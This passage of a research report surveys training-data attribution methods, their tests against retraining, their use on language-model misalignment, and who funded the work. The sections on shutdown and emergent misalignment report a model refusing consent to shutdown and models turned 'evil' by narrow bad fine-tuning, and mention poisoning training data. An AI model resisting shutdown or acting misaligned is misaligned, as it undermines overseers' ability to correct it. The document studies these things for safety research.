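The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that H⁻¹ is computable. Modern networks usually violate all three assumptions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that developers typically stop training at parameters where the gradient isn't zero and H may have no inverse.

H doesn't always have an inverse. If we replace θ in the example with three numbers by the sum of two parameters, a + b, every pair with a + b = 3 fits equally well. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount then leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss has zero curvature in that direction and H can't be inverted. In a deep network, the loss is nearly flat in many directions and curves downwards in some.

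The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to every entry on the diagonal of H. Damping makes the calculation possible, but it also shrinks the predicted effects. With two parameters, the predicted change in a + b after removing the 6 becomes −2/(2 + λ). This is −0.995 when λ is 0.01, close to the original answer of −1, but only −0.5 when λ is 2. Researchers also tend to replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, G, which includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but leaves out the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters. For common losses, G has no downward curvature.

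Stopping training early causes a different error. Suppose a developer starts the one-number model at 0 and takes a single step of gradient descent of size 0.5. The average gradient is −3, so the estimate moves to 1.5. At that point, the formula predicts that the estimate would have been 0 without the 6. If the developer repeats the step with the weight of the 6 set to zero and the other weights unchanged, the estimate moves to 0.5.

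Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured how much these problems matter. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the most estimated influence on it. They removed each of these in turn and trained the network a little further. These are the correlations between the predicted and actual changes in loss, for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters:

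| Network | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The small network had about as many parameters as Koh and Liang's, so their good result held up for a network of that size but didn't carry over to deeper ones. The correlation also depended on the training settings and the test image. Without weight decay, the small network's correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.41. For LeNet on the digits, it fell from 0.83 to 0.28 when the test image had a typical loss instead of the highest loss.

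On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But the retraining results were unreliable at this scale. When Basu and colleagues trained the same network for two more passes through the complete dataset, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679, even though they hadn't removed anything. The effect of removing a single image would be hard to distinguish from changes of that size. They suggested testing the removal of groups of images instead.

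Researchers continued to debate these experiments. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues wrote that the cause of the fragility was still unclear, and re-examined the tests for validating influence functions.

### What the formula estimates in a neural network

Roger Grosse's group at the University of Toronto accepted that the estimates matched retraining badly, but didn't conclude that the estimates were wrong. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts:

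- *Starting point.* The formula describes a small movement from the finished parameters. Retraining starts from the beginning and may end at a different solution that fits the data equally well.
- *Damping.* The damped formula favours solutions near the finished parameters, and ordinary retraining doesn't.
- *Unfinished training.* If the network hadn't converged, part of the change after retraining comes from the extra training.
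- *Straight-line approximation.* The formula extends a derivative at ε = 0 to the removal of a whole example.
- *Approximate solution.* Computers only estimate the product of the inverse matrix and the gradient.

Bae and colleagues found that the starting point, damping and unfinished training accounted for most of the mismatch between the formula and retraining. They don't regard these as errors, because in each case the two measure different things.

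The one-number model illustrates their point about unfinished training. After one step, the estimate is 1.5. If a researcher then removes the 6 and trains to convergence, the estimate stays at 1.5, so the 6 seems to have had no influence. But the same extra training with the 6 included would have moved the estimate to 3.

Bae and colleagues worked out which question the damped formula does answer, and named the answer the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θₛ be the finished parameters, whether or not training had converged. For squared error, the PBRF is the θ that minimizes

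(1/2n) Σ (f(θ, xᵢ) − f(θₛ, xᵢ))² + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)|θ − θₛ|²

The first term penalizes changes to the network's predictions on its training data, and the last penalizes changes to its parameters. With ε = −1/n, the PBRF shows how the network would change if it forgot one example while keeping its other predictions roughly the same. At θₛ, the first term has a gradient of zero and curvature G, so the same derivation as before gives exactly the formula that researchers use in practice: dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹∇L.

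They tested this on five networks trained on handwritten digits, removing random training images. The table gives the correlation between the formula's predictions and three versions of the true effect:

| Network | Retraining from the original starting point | Further training from the finished network | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
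| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The figures for retraining are lower than Basu and colleagues', partly because a random image usually has much less effect than one of the 40 most influential. They are also noisy, since Bae and colleagues removed only 20 images per network. The difference between the last column and the others is too large to be due to noise.

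This result means the formula is still useful for some purposes. Bae and colleagues show that the PBRF can identify mislabelled or influential examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also says that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice, and it presents the PBRF as a way to avoid their unrealistic assumptions.

But a developer can't use the PBRF to find out whether a model would still be dangerous if it were retrained without certain documents. The PBRF is better suited to finding which documents support something the current model does.

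### Making the matrix small enough

Even a language model's Gauss–Newton matrix is far too large to store. Koh and Liang's method avoids storing it, but needs many passes over parts of the data for each test input. Grosse's group used an approximation that takes less computation. Grosse and James Martens had developed it in 2015 to speed up training.

Consider one layer of a network, with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. It has a million weights, so its block of G has a trillion entries. But the gradient for these weights has a simple structure. On each example, it is the product of two much shorter lists of numbers, the layer's inputs a and the gradients δ at its outputs. The approximation treats a and δ as statistically independent, so the block becomes

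G ≈ A ⊗ S

where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of δδᵀ. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix by multiplying every entry of one small matrix by every entry of another. A and S have a million entries each, so a computer needs to store two million numbers instead of a trillion. It can also invert them separately, because (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. With damping, it uses the directions and curvatures of A and S to get the inverse almost as cheaply.

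The approximation ignores connections between layers and treats a and δ as independent, though they aren't. A refined version, EK-FAC, keeps the directions from the Kronecker product but remeasures the curvature along each one. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse's group combined EK-FAC with the damped formula and applied it to large language models.

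### One measure for every method

To compare attribution methods, researchers needed a common test. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. A researcher picks random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and trains a model on each. For a given test input, the attribution method gives every training example a score, and its prediction for a subset S is the sum of the scores of the examples in S:

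g(S) = Σ τᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the real outputs of the retrained models, averaged over many test inputs. It is 1 if the method always puts the retrained models in the right order, and about 0 if it does no better than chance. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each with half of the training data, and averaged the outputs of five models per subset.

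Researchers needed several models per subset because two training runs on the same data can give different results. If the variation between runs were as large as the variation between subsets, even a perfect method's predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the results from one model per subset. Averaging five models per subset would raise that limit to about 0.91. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for this noise.

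*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes two other weaknesses of the LDS. The LDS compares only ranks, so it doesn't test whether a method gets the size of an effect right. In the example of the mean, the formula predicts only half the effect of removing half the data, but it would still get a perfect LDS because it puts the subsets in the right order. The LDS also relies on adding up individual scores, which can miss joint effects. If a model can learn the same fact from either of two documents, removing one may do nothing, while removing both stops the model from learning it.

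### Datamodels and TRAK

The simplest way to get a high LDS is to retrain many models and fit the scores to the results. In *Datamodels* (2022), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, then used linear regression to predict each test output from which examples were in the subset. The predictions almost perfectly matched the average outputs of models trained on new subsets. This is good evidence that the effects of training data can be close to additive in a deep network. But accurate datamodels may require tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs, which rules them out for a large language model.

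TRAK, which Park and Ilyas developed with others at MIT, needs only a handful of trained models. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. The problem then becomes a logistic regression on the network's gradients, and the classical formula works well for logistic regression. Each gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters, so TRAK shortens it with a random projection that approximately preserves the relations between gradients. It then averages the results from several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets very small scores to zero.

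Park and colleagues report that TRAK matched the accuracy of datamodels using on average less than a hundredth of the computation. They tested it on image classifiers and on BERT, a small language model. Ordinary influence functions did much worse on the same tests. TRAK's main formula is itself an influence function, with the Gauss–Newton matrix calculated from the shortened gradients, so averaging over several models may explain much of the improvement.

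### Following each step of training

A more exact approach is to follow the effect of an example through the whole of training. In gradient descent with step size η, let dₜ be the derivative of the parameters after t steps with respect to the weight of example i. If the example takes part in the next step, then

dₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)dₜ − η∇Lᵢ(θₜ)

where ∇Lᵢ includes the factor 1/n from the average. The first term carries earlier effects forward and the second adds the example's effect on this step. Researchers call this unrolled differentiation. It doesn't assume that the loss has a single minimum or that training has converged. For the one-number model stopped after one step, it gives a derivative of exactly 1 for the 6, and so predicts that the estimate would have been 0.5 without it. That is the true answer, where the ordinary formula predicted 0.

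The difficulty is the amount of computation. Following every example forwards requires a separate list of derivatives for each one. Working backwards from a single output gives the derivatives for all examples together, but needs the state of the network at every step, in reverse order. An algorithm called REPLAY saves the network only at certain checkpoints. It reconstructs the states in between by rerunning those parts of training, as *GUILD* (2026) explains. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used REPLAY to calculate such derivatives, which it calls metagradients, for models with up to two billion parameters. It used the results to choose better training data, and to poison training data so that a model became less accurate.

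In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) applied REPLAY to attribution. They removed random sets of 1% of the training data and compared predicted and actual losses. They also fixed every random choice in training, such as the starting parameters and data order, so that only the removed examples caused differences between models. The table compares their results with those of the older methods.

| Method | Test | LDS | Main cost |
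|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | CIFAR-10, half the data removed | highest of the methods Park and colleagues compared | up to hundreds of thousands of trained models |
| TRAK | CIFAR-10, half the data removed | comparable to datamodels | a handful of trained models |
| Earlier methods, including TRAK | CIFAR-10, 1% removed, fixed random choices | 0.25 | one or a few trained models |
| MAGIC | CIFAR-10, 1% removed, fixed random choices | 0.96 | a pass forwards and back through training for each test input |
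| MAGIC | Gemma-2B language model, fine-tuning data, 1% removed | 0.97 | a pass forwards and back through training for each test input |

On Gemma-2B, the earlier methods, including the one Grosse's group had used for language models, did no better than chance. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use that method to predict the results of retraining. Bae and colleagues' distinction still applies, since the formula may describe the current network well and still fail this test.

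The top and bottom halves of the table don't measure quite the same thing. Removing 1% of the data is a small change, which suits any method based on a derivative, but a developer may want to know the effect of removing a whole category of documents. Fixing the random choices removes noise, but the prediction is then about one particular training run. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that people often want to know about a particular run, and that averaging MAGIC's results over several runs would answer the more general question.

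MAGIC also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, so many standard procedures have to be modified first. Each test input requires its own pass through training, which might be feasible for explaining one alarming answer but would mean ten thousand passes for ten thousand answers. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a compression technique to estimate the metagradients for many inputs together. The experiment on Gemma-2B covered only fine-tuning, which is far shorter than a language model's original training.

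### Who paid for the research

These are the funders that four of the main papers thank:

| Paper | Year | Funders and sponsors named |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | 2017 | Future of Life Institute, Microsoft |
| Basu and colleagues | 2020 | National Science Foundation, Amazon Web Services, Capital One and a Simons fellowship, among others |
| Bae and colleagues | 2022 | Province of Ontario, Government of Canada and corporate sponsors |
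| Park and colleagues (TRAK) | 2023 | Open Philanthropy, National Science Foundation, DARPA |

Koh and Liang's paper appeared in March 2017, four months before Liang's main Open Philanthropy grant began, so that grant can't have paid for the original work.

The Future of Life Institute had awarded Liang $255,160 for a project on predictable AI. The original project summary proposes methods for coping with changed conditions, learning the reasons behind correct answers, and detecting failures while a system is running. It doesn't mention influence functions, so the award seems to have supported a line of research that Liang hadn't listed when he applied. The passage on influence functions in the institute's September 2016 profile of him, Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, comes from an interview, Marquart (2018), *Transparent and Interpretable AI*, which the institute first published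 in February 2018 and later added to the profile. In the interview, Liang said influence functions let researchers "track precisely" how a training point affects a prediction, which overstated the method's precision for deep networks.

That award came from the institute's 2015 funding round, which was part of a $10 million programme paid for by Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the round. In its 2017 review of this contribution, *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 funded projects would have been below the cut-off without it. The review doesn't name the eight, so it is unclear whether Liang's project was one of them. Open Philanthropy also said in the review, a month before it announced Liang's main grant, that it had become more worried about researchers who present a project as AI safety but "continue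 other work that the researchers would have carried out anyway".

The most direct link to Open Philanthropy's money is through TRAK. Ilyas had held one of its AI fellowships since 2019, and the fellowship may also have funded part of the work he and Engstrom did on MAGIC while at MIT. But the fellows chose their own topics, and Open Philanthropy's description of his interests hadn't mentioned attribution.

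Grosse's award from the 2021 call came in April 2022, five months before Bae and colleagues' paper. They write that the funders in the table provided resources "in part", so the award could also have contributed, but the paper was probably well under way by April. Grosse now also works on attribution at Anthropic. MATS's *Roger Grosse* advertises a place for junior researchers to improve influence functions with him, or to use them to study problems such as emergent misalignment. Some of Open Philanthropy's money may also be reaching this research through its support for MATS.

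## What data attribution has shown about the behaviour of language models

Training-data attribution could help alignment researchers explain and correct a model's behaviour. If a chatbot objects to being shut down, the training documents that most influenced its response might show whether it is repeating a passage, imitating a familiar kind of character or acting on a more general tendency. If a model gives dangerous advice, a developer could remove the most influential examples and retrain it. Retraining is also the decisive test of an attribution method, because the documents a method identifies can look plausible even when removing them, or giving them less weight, would not change what the model does.

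### The first study of large language models

Roger Grosse, two of his Toronto students and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to apply influence functions to language models with 810 million parameters or more. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, they examined four pretrained models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Their queries were answers from an early version of Anthropic's assistant and some simple factual sentences. For each query, they estimated which passages of pretraining text made the model more likely to produce it.

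EK-FAC had made the curvature matrix manageable, so the main cost was now computing a gradient for every candidate passage. Doing this for the whole pretraining corpus would have cost as much as pretraining itself, or millions of dollars, and the researchers would have had to repeat it for each query. They used two shortcuts:

- *Filtering by words.* They kept only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This is fast, but it hides passages that are related in meaning and not in wording.
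- *Sharing the work.* They computed each passage's gradient once and compared it with dozens of queries. To fit the query gradients in memory, they compressed each gradient matrix to rank 32, which hardly changed the scores. They scanned at least 10 million passages this way, still only a fraction of the corpus.

The larger models generalized more abstractly. One query was a superintelligent agent's plan for making paperclips. For the smallest model, one influential training passage was only the word "paper" repeated many times. For the largest, the most influential passages were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI. Grosse and colleagues saw similar changes with scale in programming, mathematics and text in other languages.

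No single training passage had a dominant effect. An influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by e, or about 2.7. No passage had an influence above 1 on any of the eight queries plotted for the largest model. For an answer about trading harmlessness for helpfulness, the top passage had an influence of 0.126, so one more copy would raise the answer's probability by about 13%. If typical behaviour comes from many passages, a developer probably can't change it by deleting a handful of documents.

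### Word order

To study how facts spread, the researchers made up the sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff." They measured how much various training sentences would help a model complete it. Rewordings kept their influence as long as Pfaff's name came last. If the name came first, the influence fell, and deleting the description of his office made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

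Translation showed the same pattern. For an English-to-Mandarin query, a passage with English sentences followed by their translations had an influence of 0.116. Reversing each pair reduced the passage's influence to 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 of a passage in Mandarin only.

This resembles the reversal curse, which AISI wants theorists to be able to predict. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model uses its lower layers to represent words it has already read and its upper layers to predict the next words, so learning a name in one role doesn't teach the model to use it in the other. But they stress that the experiments tested influence functions, not the full training process. A model might still learn to reverse facts through larger changes that influence functions don't capture.

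### The wish not to be shut down

In one conversation, a user asked the assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. For the smallest model, the influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this answer but were unrelated to its subject. For the largest, the most influential passage came from a science fiction story in which the computer Hal is sorry that the crew can't stay. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert.

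The researchers found no near-identical sentences in the training text, so they concluded that the model was probably imitating such material at an abstract level. They called this only "weak evidence" against sophisticated planning, because if the model had learned to plan from a great many examples, each might have had too little influence to rank near the top.

They also cautioned that they studied pretrained models, so their results concern why the model could give the answer before fine-tuning, not why the finished assistant gave it. The assistant was also larger than any of the four models. They checked their estimates against the PBRF rather than retraining, and left open how well the PBRF captures the training effects they cared about.

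When choosing examples, they usually left out passages in which a few tokens had nearly all the influence, because these often looked irrelevant. They didn't know whether such passages were errors or real effects. Leaving them out makes the remaining list easier to interpret, but may also make the method look more sensible than it is.

Even if the imitation hypothesis is right, it is only partly reassuring, because an AI agent that imitates fictional computers could resist shutdown as they do, without any plan of its own.

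### Comparison with keyword search

An attribution method should at least be able to find the documents from which a model learned a fact. A natural baseline is BM25, a search formula that doesn't use the model. It scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

*DATE-LM* (2025) includes a comparison on an older fact-tracing benchmark, with 6,708 training examples and ten supporting examples for each test fact. For a Pythia model with a billion parameters, BM25 found 78% of the supporting examples in its top 50 results, and EK-FAC found 13%. For a Llama model of the same size, the figures were 86% and 9%.

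Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated why gradient methods do so badly. They taught a four-billion-parameter Qwen model invented facts, for example that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The model could only have learned these facts from their documents. They then counted how many of a fact's N documents each method ranked in its top N:

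| Method | 1 document per fact | 50 documents per fact |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | about 90% | below 10% |
| EK-FAC | 70% | 45% |

Adding irrelevant documents that copied the wording of the test questions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. If the model gives the correct token probability p, the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, is

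∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p/(1 − p)))

The factor 1 − p makes the gradient tiny for tokens the model predicts confidently. After training, these often include the tokens that state the fact. Most methods then average over the whole document, which weakens the signal further.

To fix this, they removed the factor and kept only each document's highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per fact, this raised the score of a simple gradient comparison from 1% to 100%. On a benchmark of real facts, removing the factor also improved predictions of what happens after retraining, by up to 4.9 times.

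The same factor may explain an odd result in the 2023 study. A book review that quoted the famous first sentence of *Anna Karenina* in full had an influence of only 0.009 on the model's completion of that sentence, perhaps because the model already assigned the correct ending a probability close to 1.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had found, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed approximation errors, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the definition of influence itself. Their most basic objection was that a change in a model's parameters needn't correspond to a change in its behaviour. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that at least some failures can be fixed, but not that influence functions can explain complex behaviour.

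Keyword search also has an advantage in these tests that it wouldn't have in most alignment work, because it does well when a fact has a distinctive name. It would be little help in explaining the answer about shutdown, which shares few words with the passages about Hal. For harmful behaviour, a better baseline is a classifier that reads the training examples and flags the bad ones.

### Removing the data behind misalignment

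Since 2023, researchers have tested attribution on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model misaligned more generally. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were bad, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. They ranked the examples by their estimated effect on an "evil" trait. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining generally reduced the trait substantially. Training on only the highest-scoring examples often made the trait stronger than training on the full dataset did. With insecure code, it raised the evil score from about 1 out of 100 to roughly 10.

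They also tried a much cheaper method. Language models seem to represent some traits as directions in their internal activity. If v is the direction for "evil" and a(x) is the model's activity on training example x, the cheap score is

v · a(x)

Kowal and colleagues derive this as a rough approximation to an influence function that measures each example's effect on the trait and not on one particular answer. The approximation leaves out the curvature matrix and all the gradients, so it is much faster:

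| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence functions | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence, the full formula applied to the trait | 1,170 seconds |
| The cheap score, v · a(x) | 57 seconds |

The times for the first two methods don't include estimating the curvature. At these rates, scoring the 10 million passages in the 2023 study would take about 134 days with influence functions and under a week with the faster score.

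Concept Influence gave the best results on the emergent misalignment tests. The score that needs less compute sometimes failed completely when the training data, such as mathematics problems with incorrect solutions, were very different from the test questions.

On more realistic data, though, the low-compute score did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations from OpenAssistant, a public dataset that is about 2–3% toxic. Training on all the data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the low-compute score ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

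### When every example is harmful

A classifier can often separate bad examples from good ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues at the nonprofit EleutherAI tested whether attribution could also find the worst examples in a dataset that was entirely bad. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Another language model then judged about 45% of its answers to 44 broader questions to be misaligned. For each row below, the researchers removed a fifth of the examples and retrained 12 times. WildGuard is a classifier for harmful content.

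| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, by WildGuard's score | little change |
| Least harmful, by WildGuard's score | about 47% |

Attribution therefore passed the decisive test and beat a reasonable baseline, but the model was still misaligned 40% of the time. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on only a tenth of the data. Training on the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points compared with a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about as much.

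Some of these differences may reflect how effective the examples are as training data in general. Training on the least influential fifth also reduced misalignment on career questions, from about 95% to just under 80%. Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain why certain examples mattered more. The influential ones were somewhat more likely to be overconfident or clearly wrong, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score.

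The rankings didn't transfer reliably between models either. Between training runs of the same model, the rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers or education. A developer probably couldn't use a small model to find the worst examples for a large one without losing much of the benefit.

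When the researchers mixed the bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with about 92% for EK-FAC. Filtering with either method changed the misalignment rate by about the same amount. A developer who suspects that some training data are openly harmful should therefore probably start with a classifier such as WildGuard.

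In all these emergent misalignment experiments, the researchers chose data that they knew would cause trouble. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied a harmful behaviour that arose by itself in OLMo 2 during training on pairs of answers, one marked as preferred. Goodfire ranked the pairs by several methods, then either removed the top 30,000 or swapped their preference labels, and repeated that stage of training. Paulo and colleagues cite the work as evidence that filtering such data effectively reduces misalignment. Goodfire's experiment is closer to the problem a developer would face, but its method was based on probes, which read a model's internal activity, so it is better evidence for scores that take little compute, like v · a(x), than for influence functions.

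### Use by AI developers

Anthropic is a likely place to find data attribution in use, since Grosse now works on it in the company's Alignment Science team. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since succeeded, Anthropic lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as interpretability methods it tried in its alignment assessment. All three examine a model's internal activity. Despite their name, attribution graphs trace an answer through the model, not back to its training data. This suggests that data attribution wasn't among Anthropic's main tools for assessing Opus 4.6. But the list may not be complete, and other developers may work differently, so someone may still have used data attribution to assess a released model.

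Anthropic has also used retraining to investigate why some of its models took harmful actions when working as agents (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). In one experiment, it ran a smaller version of its later training, focused on alignment data, on a smaller model, and the misbehaviour fell only slightly. Anthropic concluded that the main cause was a gap in its alignment training, which was mostly ordinary chat and didn't include tool use. Ranking the existing training examples wouldn't directly reveal a gap like this, because the relevant examples don't exist. A developer could use influence functions to score possible additions, but would first have to guess what was missing.

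### What this means for the funder's bet

This research gives some support to Open Philanthropy's bet on university work, because a university method reached an alignment team quickly, regardless of who funded it. In the talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) said that the Anthropic study relied heavily on the doctoral research of his student Juhan Bae. Bae's work on what influence functions estimate in a neural network was general machine-learning theory, and within about a year it was part of a study of why a model might object to shutdown.

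The alignment results have been more modest. The 2023 study produced a plausible explanation of the shutdown answer, but nobody tested it by retraining. Anthropic hoped to extend the method to fine-tuning next, but the fine-tuning experiments described here came mostly from nonprofits. Coefficient Giving helped pay for Paulo and colleagues' experiments, so its more recent support for attribution has produced direct evidence about misalignment, though outside a university. According to MATS, Grosse's projects for junior researchers also cover out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts from training that aren't in its prompt.

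The retraining tests show that attribution can find examples with an unusually large effect on misalignment, but classifiers and probes that need less compute often do about as well. Influence functions would be most valuable where harmful data look harmless, as with the lists of numbers that transmitted misalignment in the subliminal learning experiments. A text classifier would have little evidence of harm to detect in such data, while a gradient-based method might detect the effect. None of the removal experiments tested such data.

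## Whether the research would have happened anyway and whom it helped

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a grant, so the evidence on whether it made a difference is indirect. If other funders were paying for the same work, the grantee might have found the money elsewhere. The grant is more likely to have made a difference if the grantee started asking different questions after the award, or if people moved into alignment who would otherwise have done something else.

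### Other money for the same work

The Johns Hopkins grant dates from March 2020, when the NSF and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and basic science, were collecting letters of intent for a joint programme on deep learning theory. The Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning* lists two collaborations that won awards. Peter Bartlett of Berkeley led one, a five-year project whose budget BigDATAwire gives as $10 million. Its partners included Stanford, where Liang and Ganguli work, and McAllester's institute in Chicago. Bartlett and René Vidal, a professor at Kaplan and Ménard's university, Johns Hopkins, organized the programme's 2021 meeting.

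Some of this research was close to what Open Philanthropy wanted. One award summary, copied by Grantome, says that networks produce unreliable confidence scores and may make large mistakes on rare cases. In 2017, Liang had offered to work on calibrated confidence. The summary justifies the research by the growing use of deep learning in daily life and makes no argument about catastrophic risk.

The Simons Foundation later launched a Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation. Ganguli directs it, and Ménard is one of its 17 members. Here is how these programmes compare with two of Open Philanthropy's grants:

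| Funding | Length | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, Maryland (2023) | 3 years | $350,000 | about $117,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, Toronto (2020) | 4 years | $520,000 | $130,000 |
| NSF and Simons, Berkeley-led collaboration (2020 call) | 5 years | $10 million | $2 million |
| Simons, physics of learning | 4 years, with 3 more possible | up to $8 million | up to $2 million |

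The Maryland and Toronto grants were tiny compared with either programme, so deep learning theory would clearly have gone ahead without them. But Open Philanthropy's grants were an ordinary size for a single professor. If the members of the physics collaboration split its maximum budget equally, each would get about $118,000 a year, almost exactly what Goldstein got. A national programme for theorists at other universities also wouldn't have paid for Maddison's students in Toronto.

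The Simons Foundation announced the physics collaboration after AI tools had "entered our day-to-day lives", too late to have replaced a grant made in early 2020. Still, a funder with no stated interest in AI risk considered Ménard's subject worth funding.

Governments now fund learning theory as alignment research too. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute's Alignment Project started in July 2025 with over £15 million and has grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. In the first round, 60 of more than 800 applicants won awards, or fewer than 8%. Many of the rejected proposals were presumably weak, but at that rate a theorist who loses one grant can't count on getting another.

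One of the 60 projects is the best available example of alignment funding broadening a theorist's question. Eva Silverstein and Ganguli, both members of the Simons collaboration, are testing a training method that Silverstein helped develop. It is hard to predict which good solutions ordinary optimizers will find, but the new method should reach solutions according to a known probability distribution. Silverstein and Ganguli will check whether this lets them steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones", which is close to what a theorist of scheming would want to know. The Simons collaboration describes its own aim only as understanding how networks work. However, the alignment project will also test whether a change to the network speeds up training and improves performance, so some of its benefits could go to anyone who builds models.

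### Did the grantees change their questions?

Comparing a researcher's papers before and after a grant requires a rule for what counts as a change. A reasonable rule is to count a paper if it meets two conditions:

- It came out at least six months after the award, since anything earlier was probably under way already.
- Its question, method or test of success concerns unfamiliar inputs, deliberate attacks or unintended behaviour, in a way that the researcher's earlier papers didn't.

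The table applies this rule to some examples, which show what a change would look like but are too few to estimate a rate.

| Researcher | Before the grant | After the grant, counts as a change | After the grant, doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison | Methods for estimating gradients; the Go-playing program AlphaGo | Covariate shift (2022); ToolEmu (2023) | A competition on combinatorial optimization (2022) |
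| Goldstein | Why bad solutions are hard to find (2019); guess-and-check training (2023) | No clear example | Further work on why networks generalize |
| Liang | Influence functions, including attacks on training data (2017) | A cybersecurity benchmark for AI agents | Further work on attacks and robustness |

Maddison's record best fits a change in research direction. The University of Toronto's *Chris J. Maddison* credits him with gradient estimation techniques that are now standard tools, and with helping to found the AlphaGo project. After the grant, he worked on what makes a representation reliable when inputs change. He also co-authored ToolEmu, which tests AI agents in a simulated environment. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) explains that ToolEmu measures, among other things, how often agents act on unwarranted assumptions when their instructions are ambiguous. But the Vector Institute's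 *Chris Maddison* lists his interests as scaling laws, machine learning and drug discovery, so alignment hasn't become his main focus.

Goldstein's group was already studying this question in 2019, so the grant is very unlikely to have changed what he studied. If it made a difference, it affected how much of this work he could do.

Liang's case is harder to judge, because his project for the Future of Life Institute was already about making AI more predictable, and later papers on that subject would continue earlier research. His work changed more clearly when Open Philanthropy called for benchmarks that test language-model agents on consequential real-world tasks, and he led a Stanford project under that call to measure such agents' cybersecurity capabilities. The grant was for $2,937,000, slightly more than his two general grants combined. Open Philanthropy chose the area and Liang moved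 into it, but the resulting benchmark has little to do with learning theory.

Even a complete count of papers could misstate the grants' effect. Liang planned to spend only a fifth of his research time on the agenda described in Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, so most of his output could have looked the same even if the money had changed everything in that fifth. The field also moved towards language models after 2022, and many researchers without alignment funding started to study the models' safety. A fair count would therefore compare the grantees with similar professors who didn't get grants.

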